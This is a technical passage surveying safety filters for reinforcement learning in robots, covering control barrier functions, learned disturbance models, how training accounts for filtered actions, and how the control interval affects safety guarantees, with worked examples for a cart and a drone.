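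Wind gusts need different mathematics because they can change at every step. If the error at each step averages zero regardless of what happened before, positive and negative errors partly cancel. The running sum of these errors is a martingale, and Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that it strays far from zero, given the variance of the errors and the size of the largest possible one. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) applies the inequality to discrete-time barriers. It requires the barrier condition to hold only on average and bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

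Suppose the cart starts a metre from the wall with η = 0.01, and random errors have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres and never exceed 1 centimetre. By the usual form of Freedman's inequality, the chance of touching the wall within 200 steps is below one in 20,000, even with no uncertainty margin in the filter. With η = 0.2 the bound becomes useless, because the average condition would let the cart reach the wall within a few dozen steps, where the next gust has an even chance of pushing it through.

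The martingale bound suits noise such as gusts, but not the errors of a fitted model. If the Gaussian process underestimates a slope, that error doesn't average out, so a safety layer that must handle both needs an interval for the slope and can use the bound only for the gusts.

### How the control interval gets into the data

In Cheng and colleagues' method, the functions f and g predict the state at the end of a control interval. A designer often derives them from a differential equation with Euler's method, which multiplies the rate of change at the start of the interval by Δt. For a cart with position x, velocity v and controlled acceleration u, the predicted next position is x + vΔt, which omits the term ½uΔt². With an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and an interval of a tenth of a second, the missing term is 2.5 centimetres.

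Because the residual is measured over complete transitions, it includes this discretization error along with friction, slopes and other unmodelled effects, and the designer doesn't have to identify the source of each part. But the fit holds only for the interval at which the cart collected the data. Halving Δt halves a steady drift per step but reduces the term ½uΔt² to a quarter. No single factor converts the old residuals into new ones, so changing the control rate means collecting new data. Irregular intervals also distort the residuals. At 1 metre per second, a decision that comes 20 milliseconds late adds 2 centimetres to the measured residual.

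The missing term also depends on the action, whereas Cheng and colleagues' residual depends on the state alone. At one and the same state, full acceleration gives an error of +2.5 centimetres and full braking −2.5. If the agent tries both equally often, the fitted mean is near zero and the spread counts as noise. The standard deviation σ describes the uncertainty of that mean, so it keeps shrinking as data accumulate. After 100 visits it is about 2.5 millimetres, and a margin of 2σ covers only a fifth of the error that full acceleration will cause. More data make the interval narrower and no more correct. (Cheng and colleagues' own pendulum has an action-dependent residual, since its nominal mass and length are wrong and both change the effect of a torque.)

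Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, fit one Gaussian process to both the drift and the effect of the action, so the uncertainty depends on the action. For example, if the data leave the strength of the brakes in doubt, hard braking has a wider uncertainty interval than gentle braking. The margin grows with the length of a vector that contains the action, so the filter's constraint is no longer linear, but the problem remains convex and standard solvers for second-order cone programs can handle it. Their probabilistic guarantee applies to each time interval between decisions, so it doesn't cover an episode either. They leave the case of fixed, non-random dynamics to future work.

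Their model predicts the time derivative of the state. So does the model of Emam and colleagues, who subtract f and g u from a noisy measurement of the derivative and fit one Gaussian process per state component to what remains. The intervals for the components form a box, and the filter checks the barrier at every corner, which means 64 corners for a six-component state. Because the derivative of h is linear in the disturbance, the worst corner gives the same kind of margin as before, with the slope of h in place of p.

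A derivative model is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on one particular control interval, but the derivative is hard to measure. Few sensors report every component, and Dhiman and colleagues suggest approximating it with the finite difference (s_{t+1} − s_t)/Δt, provided the interval is small enough. For a car braking at 5 metres per second squared, the finite difference of position over 0.1 seconds gives the average speed, which is 0.25 metres per second below the speed at the start. A shorter interval reduces this bias but amplifies sensor noise. If each position reading is off by about 1 millimetre, the finite difference has an error of about 0.014 metres per second over 0.1 seconds and 0.14 metres per second over 0.01 seconds.

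Niu, Zhang and Clark, in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, bound the bias from estimating a derivative with a difference quotient, rather than assuming it is negligible. They compute the difference quotient from one recorded transition, then add up how far the true derivative could differ from it at another state, under another action and at another moment within the interval. This gives a worst-case, non-probabilistic guarantee for all times between decisions, but it requires known Lipschitz constants for the otherwise unknown dynamics.

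The guarantee is also conservative, because one term in the safety margin equals twice the system's estimated speed times the steepest slope of h, and this term doesn't vanish as Δt goes to zero. For the cart with directly controlled speed, the condition would allow at most a third of the approach speed that the ordinary continuous-time condition permits, even with arbitrarily fast sampling.

### Estimates that adapt at every step

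Ground conditions, batteries and motors change, so a model updated only at the end of an episode may adapt too late. The adaptive kernel model of Ohnishi and colleagues predicts the change s_{t+1} − s_t from the state and action, and updates its weights after each step. They split the model into a part linear in the action and a remainder, and use a sparse fit to push the remainder towards zero. The filter uses only the linear part, which keeps its optimization simple.

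The layer requires a fixed extra margin ρ₁ in the predicted barrier value instead of using an uncertainty interval. If h changes by at most ν per unit of distance and the prediction is within ρ₁/ν of the true next state, the true state meets the ordinary condition. For the cart, where ν is 1, a margin of 4 millimetres allows for a prediction error of up to 4 millimetres.

Early predictions may be much worse. Ohnishi and colleagues assume that every poor prediction moves the weights closer to a set of good weights by at least some minimum amount, so only a limited number of poor predictions can occur. If the squared distance to the good set starts at 4 and each poor prediction reduces it by at least 0.01, at most 400 can occur. Their theorem therefore guarantees only recovery after a violation. It also assumes that a single set of weights fits all the data, which fails if the dynamics keep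 changing.

A disturbance observer drops the map from states to residuals altogether and estimates only the disturbance acting now. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan run a prediction ŝ alongside the real system:

dŝ/dt = f(s) + g(s) a + d̂ − κ(ŝ − s)

Here f and g are rates of change, d̂ is the current estimate of the disturbance, and κ pulls the prediction back towards the measured state. After each sampling period T, the gap between prediction and measurement sets a new estimate:

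d̂ = −κ (ŝ − s) / (e^{κT} − 1)

Suppose an unmodelled drift pushes the cart towards the wall at 0.04 metres per second, with κ = 1 and T = 0.1. After one period the prediction lags by 3.8 millimetres, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.036 metres per second, which stays the same while the drift is constant. With T = 0.01 the estimate is 0.0396 metres per second. The observer gets close to the true drift after a single sample, whereas a Gaussian process might need many visits to the same stretch of track.

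The filter subtracts a precomputed bound on the remaining error, which shrinks to zero as T does. To compute this bound, the designer must know a Lipschitz constant for the disturbance and a limit on its size at one reference state. During the first period, before any estimate exists, only the disturbance's worst-case size is available. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan find their bound quite conservative in most cases and suggest getting a tighter one by simulating a few disturbances chosen by the designer. The tighter bound may work well in practice, but it is based on a sample of test cases and has no proof.

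An observer also doesn't store what it estimated at each location. If the track always slopes down near the wall, the observer has to estimate the slope again on every approach, one sample late. A learned model can anticipate the slope. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024) combine a learned model with an observer in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*. A neural network learns the residual, including the part that depends on the action, and the observer estimates what is left. They argue that an observer converges slowly if it alone has to correct a very poor nominal model, and that a learned model usually can't follow fast changes such as wind. In their simulations, the wind's direction turned at 5 hertz, which no function of the robot's state could reproduce.

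Kalaria and colleagues still assume a known bound on how fast the disturbance changes. Their algorithm lists the observer's error bound as an input, but the barrier condition they print adds the estimated disturbance without subtracting that bound. As printed, the condition leaves no margin for error in the estimate.

### A margin read off held-out data

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use no nominal model. They describe the state by a longer vector z, which contains the original coordinates and a set of bell-shaped functions of them, and fit a linear rule z_{t+1} ≈ A z_t + B a_t to recorded transitions. This rule is a finite version of the Koopman operator, which represents nonlinear dynamics as linear dynamics on functions of the state. A barrier that is affine in z can be curved in the original coordinates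 while the filter remains a quadratic program, which in principle avoids the restriction to flat-faced safe sets.

The longer vector never captures the dynamics exactly, so Kushwaha and Biron measure the error on transitions they kept out of the fit. They calculate how much each error would change the barrier value, take a percentile of these changes, such as the 95th, and require that much extra margin at every step. With 1,000 held-out transitions, the 95th percentile is roughly the 950th smallest change. If the margin were 6 millimetres for the cart, it would have the same effect on the speed limit as the Gaussian process with k_δ = 2.

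This margin doesn't require a kernel, a Lipschitz constant or Gaussian tails, but it does require future transitions to resemble the held-out ones. That resemblance weakens during training because the agent changes its policy to reach new states. The margin is also the same across the whole state space, whereas a Gaussian process was supposed to provide one that widens where data are scarce. The 95 per cent figure again applies to a single transition.

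The size of the margin is still useful because the designer can compute it before training starts. Kushwaha and Biron treat a large margin as a warning that the filter will not work well on that machine. They likewise treat slack as a sign that the condition can't be met, never as part of a safety certificate. However, computing the margin requires recorded runs, which the machine has to make without this filter's protection.

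## How the learning algorithm accounts for corrected actions

In the wall example, the policy proposed a speed of 1.0 metres per second and the safety layer executed 0.2. When the learning algorithm updates the policy from that step, it can use either the proposed action or the executed action, which produced the outcome.

The choice matters in policy-gradient algorithms, where the policy outputs a probability distribution, such as a bell curve of speeds, and the agent tries a sample from it. If the result beats the algorithm's estimate of the expected reward, the update makes that sample more likely. If that estimate is slightly too low, every result looks good, but the errors cancel on average because samples fall on both sides of the bell curve's centre. If the record contains the executed speed of 0.2 each time, the errors don't cancel, because every update pulls the policy the same way.

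*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) says that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own data, must store the action the policy proposed, along with the next state and reward that the executed action produced. Off-policy algorithms can store either action because they can learn from another controller's choices. If they store the executed action, they treat the safety layer as an expert to learn from.

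### The layer as part of the environment

The simplest approach stores the proposed action and counts the safety layer as part of the machine. The agent then learns to drive a cart with a built-in speed governor. If φ(s, a) is the action the layer executes when the policy proposes a in state s, the agent faces these transition probabilities and rewards:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

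The learning algorithm needs no changes. It estimates values for proposed actions rather than corrected ones. At 0.9 metres, proposals of 1.0 and 0.2 have the same value because the safety layer turns both into the same action.

Every proposal from 0.2 upwards leads to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this problem "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the bell curve is centred on 1.0 and rarely reaches below 0.2, nearly all its samples get the same reward, so the policy gets almost no signal to lower its proposals. It may never learn that 0.1 would have been better than 0.2, and it will drive into the wall if an engineer later removes the layer.

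Emam and colleagues add that the layer's output can change abruptly near unsafe states. For the learning algorithm, this amounts to a sharp change in the dynamics, which is hard to learn.

### Adding past corrections to the policy

Cheng and colleagues object that this approach keeps updating the policy around proposals the machine never carried out. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the layer steers around it, they want the next update to start from the detour. They therefore add all earlier corrections to the policy's output before filtering it again:

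executed action = π_k(s) + (c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{k−1}) + c_k

Here π_k(s) is the action sampled from the learned policy after k updates, and c_j is the correction the safety layer made in round j. In round 0, the cart's policy proposes 1.0 and the layer adds c_0 = −0.8, so the cart drives at 0.2. If the policy still outputs 1.0 in round 1, the new proposal is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the layer leaves it unchanged. If the update has lowered the output to 0.95, the proposal is 0.15. The agent now explores around 0.2, the speed the cart drove in round 0.

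Each earlier correction depends on the policy from the same round, so an exact implementation would have to store every earlier policy and solve every earlier quadratic program again at each decision. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network on recorded data to approximate the sum of these corrections, so each decision requires only two networks and one quadratic program.

The safety guarantee still holds with this approximation because the quadratic program runs last. It takes the complete proposal, including the second network's output, and checks the action the machine will execute. A badly trained network leads to larger corrections, but the executed action must still meet the barrier condition, under the same assumptions as before.

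The approximation affects the quality of the proposals because the layer's correction depends on the sampled action, but the network's only input is the state. Suppose that in one state the policy proposes 1.0 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The corrections are −0.8 and zero, and a network fitted by least squares learns their average, −0.4. The next proposals are 0.6, which is still too fast, and −0.3, which needlessly drives the cart away from the wall. Emam and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate network could impair learning.

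Cheng and colleagues also prove a performance bound for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update may change the policy's distribution:

J(proposal in round k) ≥ J(executed controller in round k − 1) − 2λγδ/(1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. δ is the limit on the change in distribution, and λ measures how far the new proposals' average value can differ from the old controller's in any one state.

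The left side leaves out the latest correction so that the two controllers being compared differ only by the policy update, which TRPO keeps small. The executed controller in round k − 1 is the old policy's output plus the corrections c_0 to c_{k−1}, and the proposal in round k is the new policy's output plus the same corrections. The executed controller in round k also contains c_k, whose size TRPO doesn't limit, so the bound doesn't cover that controller. Cheng and colleagues consider this a minor issue because c_k soon shrinks to zero as the proposals become safe. They observed this in their pendulum runs, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

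Once a network replaces the exact sum, the two controllers no longer share the same corrections. They also differ by the network's error, which TRPO doesn't limit either, so the performance bound may fail. This matters little in practice because the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, yet for δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5 the bound allows a single update to reduce it by 99.

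### Differentiating through the quadratic program

Emam and colleagues avoid the second network by giving the learning algorithm the layer's formula. They use soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm with two parts: the actor is the policy, and the critic is a network Q that estimates the long-term value of an action. Both train on the executed action a_exec. The critic minimizes

½ (Q(s, a_exec) − r − γ V(s′))²

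where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, again with the layer in place. The actor minimizes

τ log π(a_prop | s) − Q(s, a_exec)

The first term, weighted by τ, rewards the policy for spreading out its proposed actions. To reduce the second term, the algorithm needs the derivative of a_exec with respect to a_prop. It gets this derivative by solving a system of linear equations derived from the optimality conditions of the quadratic program.

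With one barrier constraint, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is the identity matrix I when the layer doesn't intervene, because the two actions are equal. When it intervenes, the derivative is I − nnᵀ, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the constraint's boundary. A robot moving along a wall still learns whether to drive faster or slower along it, but loses the learning signal for motion towards the wall. The cart's action has only one dimension, so it loses the whole signal. Action aliasing therefore remains a problem.

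Emam and colleagues' squared slack penalty lets a very small part of the signal through. In the wall example, the derivative is 100/(100 + l), or about one ten-thousandth when the weight l is one million. The actor's spread term probably helps more, because it keeps some proposed actions below the limit, where the derivative is one.

Emam and colleagues compared differentiating through the safety layer with two baselines over ten random seeds. One baseline treated the layer as part of the environment, and the other added Cheng and colleagues' correction network. For a wheeled robot among round obstacles, differentiating through the layer helped only slightly, which they attribute to the layer's smooth behaviour there. In a line of five cars, where the layer could make the controlled car brake or accelerate sharply, the method learned much faster than both baselines. The baseline without a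 correction network failed to learn a useful policy in several runs. Differentiating through the layer requires extra computation during training because every update solves a batch of quadratic programs.

A critic trained this way also learns low values for the areas around the obstacles in its training course, because the layer slows the robot there. Those values are wrong once the obstacles move. Emam and colleagues correct this by leaving the layer out of the next state's value V(s′), so that the critic estimates future rewards as if there were no obstacles. The layer still filters every executed action. In 200 new obstacle courses, the wheeled robot reached its goal in 63 per cent of cases with this change and 17 per cent without it. A robot trained without obstacles or a layer reached its goal in 81 per cent. For a simulated quadcopter, the change raised the completion rate from 52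 to 69 per cent.

### Penalizing corrections

A penalty on corrections solves the aliasing problem directly. Proposals of 0.3 and 1.0 still produce the same motion, but the larger one receives a larger penalty, so training pushes the policy to lower its proposal.

Yang and colleagues combine such a penalty with their solver-free filter, in which the action is a velocity v. If the proposal meets the continuous-time condition, ∇hᵀv_prop ≥ −αh, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise it executes

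v_safe = v_prop + [(−αh − ∇hᵀv_prop) / ‖∇h‖²] ∇h

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal misses the condition, and the filter moves the velocity just far enough along the gradient of h to make it up. The algorithm then adds this term to the reward:

r_cbf = min(∇hᵀv_prop + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_prop − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part is the negative of the same shortfall. The exponential part is zero when there is no correction and approaches −1 as the correction grows, with σ setting how quickly.

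For the cart at 0.9 metres, h is 0.1 and ∇h is −1. With α = 2 per second, the proposed action misses the condition by 0.8 and the filter executes 0.2, as in the discrete-time example. With σ = 0.5, the reward term is −0.8 − 0.92 = −1.72. For a proposal of 0.3, it would be only −0.14. Yang and colleagues multiply the term by 100 in their navigation task, where moving towards the goal at full speed earns at most 20 points per step and a collision loses 1. The penalty therefore outweighs the rest of the reward whenever the filter makes a sizeable correction.

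In that task, an agent crosses a square area with randomly placed obstacles to reach a goal. Yang and colleagues trained four versions in 4,096 parallel environments and tested each in 1,000 random ones. These are the success rates without domain randomization, the practice of varying the dynamics during training:

| Used in training | Success with filter in the test | Success without filter in the test |
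|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter in place, the reward term makes almost no difference. When the filter is removed after training, an agent trained with the filter but without the reward term does worse than one trained with no protection, because it learned to rely on the filter's corrections.

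Most of the safe behaviour that remains without a filter seems to come from the reward term, since the success rates of 92.7 per cent for the combination and 91.9 per cent for the reward term alone are too close to separate in 1,000 tests. The gap widened when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the dynamics, with rates of 91.7 and 87.6 per cent respectively. They report one success rate per version and no spread across training runs, so even this larger gap is weak evidence.

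Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter because noisy position estimates make it unreliable on a real humanoid robot. But without the filter, the policy has no barrier guarantee, and it failed in 73 of 1,000 test runs.

### A drone trained with a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the same idea on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, but with a model predictive safety filter instead of a barrier function. At each decision, this filter plans a sequence of inputs that keeps the drone within its limits for the next 0.4 seconds despite a bounded model error. The plan must end in a set of states where a backup controller can keep the drone safe. The filter executes the first input of a plan that stays close to the action the policy proposed. It looks further ahead than a one-step barrier check and needs more computation, but it raises the same question of how the learning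 algorithm should account for corrected actions.

They changed the training in three ways. They filtered the actions, subtracted w‖a_prop − a_exec‖² from the reward, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. The policy learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, so it stored the proposed actions. The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds at 50 decisions per second. A perfect flight would have scored 250. The averages below come from five training runs, each tested from 100 starting points:

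| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| All three changes, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All three changes, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The scores with a filter have a standard deviation of about 14 to 17 points, so the lead of 214.1 over 210.3 is small. The other differences are clearer. Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one lowered its score by about 22 points. The policy with w = 1 could hardly fly without its filter. With a penalty ten times heavier, the average score did not depend on the filter, but the drone still broke its limits in tests without it.

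During training, the drone violated its limits in 82.8 per cent of steps with none of the three changes and in 0.22 per cent with all of them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the filter's slack variables. Training with all three changes needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so the filtered agent needed roughly twice the computing time in this simulation. Needing fewer steps is a greater advantage on real hardware, where each step takes flying time.

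The real drone flew simulation-trained policies with the filter on, at 25 decisions per second. Over five flights each, the policy with w = 1 averaged 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for ordinary training with a violation penalty. Its 20 per cent gain over ordinary training therefore shrinks to about 1.4 per cent when the baseline also has a safety penalty. The team excluded outliers when setting the filter's error bound, so the bound was 0.0515 although the largest measured error was 0.1267. The flights therefore tested performance under a filter whose formal guarantee did not cover every measured error.

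### Whether filtering harms learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't remove the best actions. Such a filter replaces every action that would take the machine out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already contained the core of the argument. It compares the original environment with one wrapped in a filter that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward in both. Conversely, any policy combined with the filter amounts to a safe policy in the original environment. The best reward in the wrapped environment therefore equals the best reward any safe policy can earn. The proof holds whichever safe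 action the filter substitutes, even if it chooses one at random.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues extends an existing convergence guarantee to filtered training, so the learning algorithm must already converge on ordinary problems of this kind. Every episode must also start in the largest safe set, rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time. The same filter must stay on after training.

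A barrier-function layer is usually not a perfect filter. At 0.9 metres with η = 0.2, it reduces a proposed speed of 0.5 to 0.2, although 0.5 would leave the cart 5 centimetres from the wall and still able to stop. If the goal is 2 centimetres from the wall, the cart needs eight decisions to reach it instead of one. The layer would be a perfect filter with η = 1, an exact model and the largest possible safe set. For a smaller η, the same argument shows only that training can find the best policy among those that meet the barrier condition.

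Using a Gaussian process departs from the theorem in two more ways. Its uncertainty margin makes the filter block more safe actions. Each refit also changes the filter, and therefore the agent's environment, until the model settles.

Oh and colleagues also tested imperfect filters. They trained neural networks in simulation to provide a fallback policy and recognize unsafe states, then used them to filter a simulated car's actions in two tasks over five seeds. The filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of unfiltered soft actor-critic. Their theorem does not cover learning speed, but the filter that simulated the fallback manoeuvre before each decision also sped up learning when the task was to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. This was probably because the agent wasted less time on crashes. The gain was smaller in the other task, where the car could often reach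 its goal without going near an obstacle.

Most reported harms concern how a filter affects a given controller, not the best achievable reward. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how a barrier filter can spoil a controller that works well by itself. The filtered system may settle at the wrong point, circle forever or drift away without limit. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar stops at the pillar's edge, because the nearest safe velocity there is zero. An agent that trains with the filter can learn to propose a sideways velocity before it reaches the pillar. Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for linear systems by tuning the controller together with the filter's α and the weights it gives to different corrections.

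*Safe Reinforcement Learning Via Projection On A Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) finds that projecting actions generally disrupts Q-learning, which learns action values and then picks the action with the highest one. Suppose the cart stores only executed speeds. At 0.9 metres it never collects data on speeds above 0.2, so its value estimate for 1.0 is a guess. If that guess is too high, the agent proposes 1.0 and the layer executes 0.2, even if 0.1 has a higher estimated value than 0.2. Searching only among the allowed speeds would have found 0.1. The paper reports that a simple alternative solves the problem for Q-learning, and that simple corrections keep policy gradients unbiased.

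The remaining choice is whether to treat the layer as part of the environment or, as Emam and colleagues do, build it into the policy. Markgraf and colleagues found that action aliasing does more harm when the layer is part of the policy. This may be because the layer's derivative, I − nnᵀ, removes the part of the gradient along n exactly, whereas a critic that learns the layer's effect from data only approximates the flat region and may keep some slope there. When both versions used suitable countermeasures, the policy version matched or outperformed the environment version across a range of tasks.

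This seems to conflict with the car-following result, where differentiating through the layer clearly performed better. The two studies used different tasks, and soft actor-critic's spread term may have limited the harm from aliasing for Emam and colleagues' agent. The theory doesn't yet resolve the conflict, because Markgraf and colleagues analyze only algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem. This excludes PPO and soft actor-critic, which produced most of the experimental results above.

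## How the control interval changes the guarantee

The decay parameter η limits how much margin a system may lose per decision, so what it permits per second depends on how often the agent decides. The continuous-time rate α limits the loss per second directly. If dh/dt ≥ −αh holds throughout a control interval, the margin at the end is at least exp(−αΔt) times the margin at the start. The discrete-time barrier condition requires at least 1 − η times the starting margin, so the two limits agree when

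η = 1 − exp(−αΔt)

or, solved for the rate, α = −ln(1 − η)/Δt. With η = 0.2, α is about 2.2 per second at 10 decisions per second and about 22 at 100. A robot one metre from a wall may approach it at 2 metres per second in the first case and at 20 in the second. If it always drives at its limit, it is still 33 centimetres away after half a second at the lower rate. At the higher rate, only about a hundredth of a millimetre is left.

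Two experiments with the same η are comparable only if they also share a control rate. Ohnishi and colleagues used η = 0.01 on a quadrotor controlled 50 times per second, which makes α about 0.5 per second. A filter with η = 0.2 at 10 decisions per second has an α of about 2.2 per second, so it is only about four times as permissive, even though its η is twenty times as large. To keep the same behaviour at 100 decisions per second, an engineer would have to lower that filter's η to 0.022.

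For short intervals, η is close to αΔt. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same correspondence by dividing the permitted loss per step by the step's length. The approximation gets worse as the interval grows. With α = 2 per second and Δt = 0.1 seconds, it gives 0.2, and the exact value is 0.18. With Δt = 0.5 seconds, it gives 1 instead of 0.63, which would let the system use up its whole margin in one step. A fixed η also assumes a fixed interval, so an agent that chooses how long to hold each action, like the one in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), would need a new η for every decision.

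The rate also changes how far missed conditions can let the system drift. The limit on that drift is ε/η, and a filter that keeps α fixed has a smaller η at a higher rate. Suppose the condition fails by 1 millimetre per decision at 10 decisions per second, with η = 0.2. The drift can then reach 5 millimetres. What happens at 100 decisions per second depends on where the millimetre comes from:

| Source of the missed millimetre | ε at 100 decisions per second | Limit on the drift |
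|---|---|---|
| Overshoot of fixed size on every move | 1 mm | 45 mm |
| Unmodelled steady drift of 1 cm per second | 0.1 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Omitted term ½uΔt², with u = 0.2 m/s² | 0.01 mm | 0.45 mm |

Shortening the control interval makes the first error nine times as harmful and hardly changes the effect of the second. It helps only with errors that shrink faster than the interval does.

### The path between two decisions

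The discrete-time condition compares the margin at two instants and does not check the path between them. Suppose an agent moves at 2 metres per second towards a post with a radius of 5 centimetres and chooses an action every tenth of a second. Let h be its distance from the surface of the post. At one decision, the agent is 10 centimetres short of the post's centre, so h is 5 centimetres. At the next, it has driven through the post and is 10 centimetres beyond the centre, so h is again 5 centimetres. This step meets the condition for every η, even for η = 0, which forbids any loss of margin.

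The continuous-time condition would have rejected the same action. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 5 centimetres, it limits the approach speed to 0.1 metres per second.

A higher control rate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At 50 decisions per second, the agent covers 4 centimetres per step and can no longer jump over this post, but it could still jump over a cable.

An affine barrier also guarantees safety between samples if the system moves in a straight line at constant speed. The barrier value h then changes at a constant rate, so its lowest value is at one of the two ends. If both ends are safe, so is every point between them. The same holds for any concave barrier, such as one that keeps a robot inside a round arena, because a straight line between two points in a disc never leaves the disc. It doesn't hold for a barrier that keeps the robot away from a post, since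 a straight line between two safe points can pass through the post. Cheng and colleagues' restriction to affine barriers therefore also gives inter-sample safety, but only for straight paths.

Systems with a controlled force rarely follow straight paths between decisions. Suppose a cart is 1 centimetre from a wall and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The filter chooses an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared away from the wall and holds it for 0.1 seconds. The cart needs 1.25 centimetres to stop, so it hits the wall. Without the wall, it would have reversed and returned to exactly 1 centimetre by the next decision. If h is the distance to the wall, the step therefore meets the barrier condition for every η, and the collision occurs even though the barrier is affine and the prediction is exact.

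If the acceleration never exceeds A, the cart's distance from the wall can fall at most AΔt²/8 below the smaller of its values at the start and end of the interval. That is 1.25 centimetres here and about an eighth of a millimetre at 100 decisions per second. Subtracting this margin from h extends the safety guarantee from the ends of the interval to the whole interval.

### The continuous-time condition, checked once per step

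Many layers avoid the nonlinear discrete-time condition by checking the continuous-time one at each decision. Yang and colleagues analyse what this costs for a system whose action is its velocity v, so that a held action moves it from q to q + vΔt. The barrier value at the end of the step is

h(q + vΔt) = h(q) + Δt ∇h(q)ᵀv + R

where R is the error of replacing h by its tangent at q. The filter ensures that ∇h(q)ᵀv ≥ −αh(q). This gives

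h(q + vΔt) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(q) − |R|

which has the form of a discrete-time condition with η = αΔt and a slack of |R|. If μ(Δt) is the largest |R| that can occur, the same argument that gave the limit ε/η now gives the theorem:

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h_0 − μ(Δt)/(αΔt)

Yang and colleagues also prove that μ(Δt) shrinks faster than Δt, so the last term vanishes as the interval goes to zero.

The theorem assumes that the system is a single integrator, meaning that the action sets the velocity directly. The barrier must have a continuous gradient, and αΔt must be greater than zero and at most 1. The filtered controller must be a function of the state that varies at a limited rate. Some closed and bounded set must also contain every state the system visits, because otherwise μ might be infinite. That set can be much larger than the safe set, so this condition doesn't presuppose that the system stays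 safe.

An agent in training violates the assumption about the controller because it samples its actions at random, so it may act differently each time it visits the same state. The proof still holds if the agent's speed is limited. It requires only a bound on the error in each step, and a speed limit provides one by restricting how far the agent can move in that step.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and must stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 metre, with h = 1 − ‖q‖² and α = 2 per second. Here |R| is the squared length of the step, which is 0.01 at Δt = 0.1 seconds. Dividing by αΔt = 0.2 gives 0.05, so h can fall to −0.05. Near the boundary, h changes by about 2 for each metre, so the robot can end up about 0.025 metres outside the circle. At Δt = 0.01 seconds, the same calculation gives 0.0025 metres.

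A robot that keeps trying to circle along the boundary reaches this limit. Each step along a tangent carries it slightly outwards, until it is 2.5 centimetres outside and the inward motion that the filter requires cancels the outward drift. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the robot stays within a slightly larger circle than the designer specified. To keep it within the intended circle, the designer has to specify a radius about 2.5 centimetres smaller.

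The error is harmless for a round pillar or a flat wall. A robot moving in a straight line is always at least as far from the pillar as the tangent approximation gives. If the robot holds its velocity for a time t, its distance from the pillar is at least (1 − αt) times the starting distance. This is never negative while αt is at most 1, so the robot is safe throughout the interval. Checking the continuous-time condition at the first instant is therefore enough to prevent the jump over the post that the discrete-time condition allowed.

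This argument requires a separate condition for each obstacle. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues instead use a single barrier, the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. Its gradient points away from that nearest surface. Where two surfaces are equally near, the gradient jumps from one direction to the other, so the barrier isn't smooth there and the theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose the policy keeps proposing to drive diagonally into a corner at 1 metre per second, or about 0.71 metres per second towards each wall. The filter slows only the motion towards the nearer wall. The other wall soon becomes the nearer one and the filter switches to it, so the filter protects each wall only about half the time. With α = 2, the agent reaches the corner about 0.7 seconds after the filter first intervenes, still approaching each wall at an average of 0.35 metres per second.

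A shorter interval only makes the filter switch more often. Near a corner, R can be as large as the length of the step, so the theorem's error term, μ(Δt)/(αΔt), is at least half a metre at every control rate.

The remedy is to impose one condition per nearby surface. The argument for pillars and walls then applies to each surface, as long as some velocity meets all the conditions at once. However, the single-constraint formula that Yang and colleagues use in place of a solver no longer applies in general. Their agents still reached the goal in 99 per cent of tests with the filter on, so the corner case is probably rare in that task.

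### How often the filter has to run

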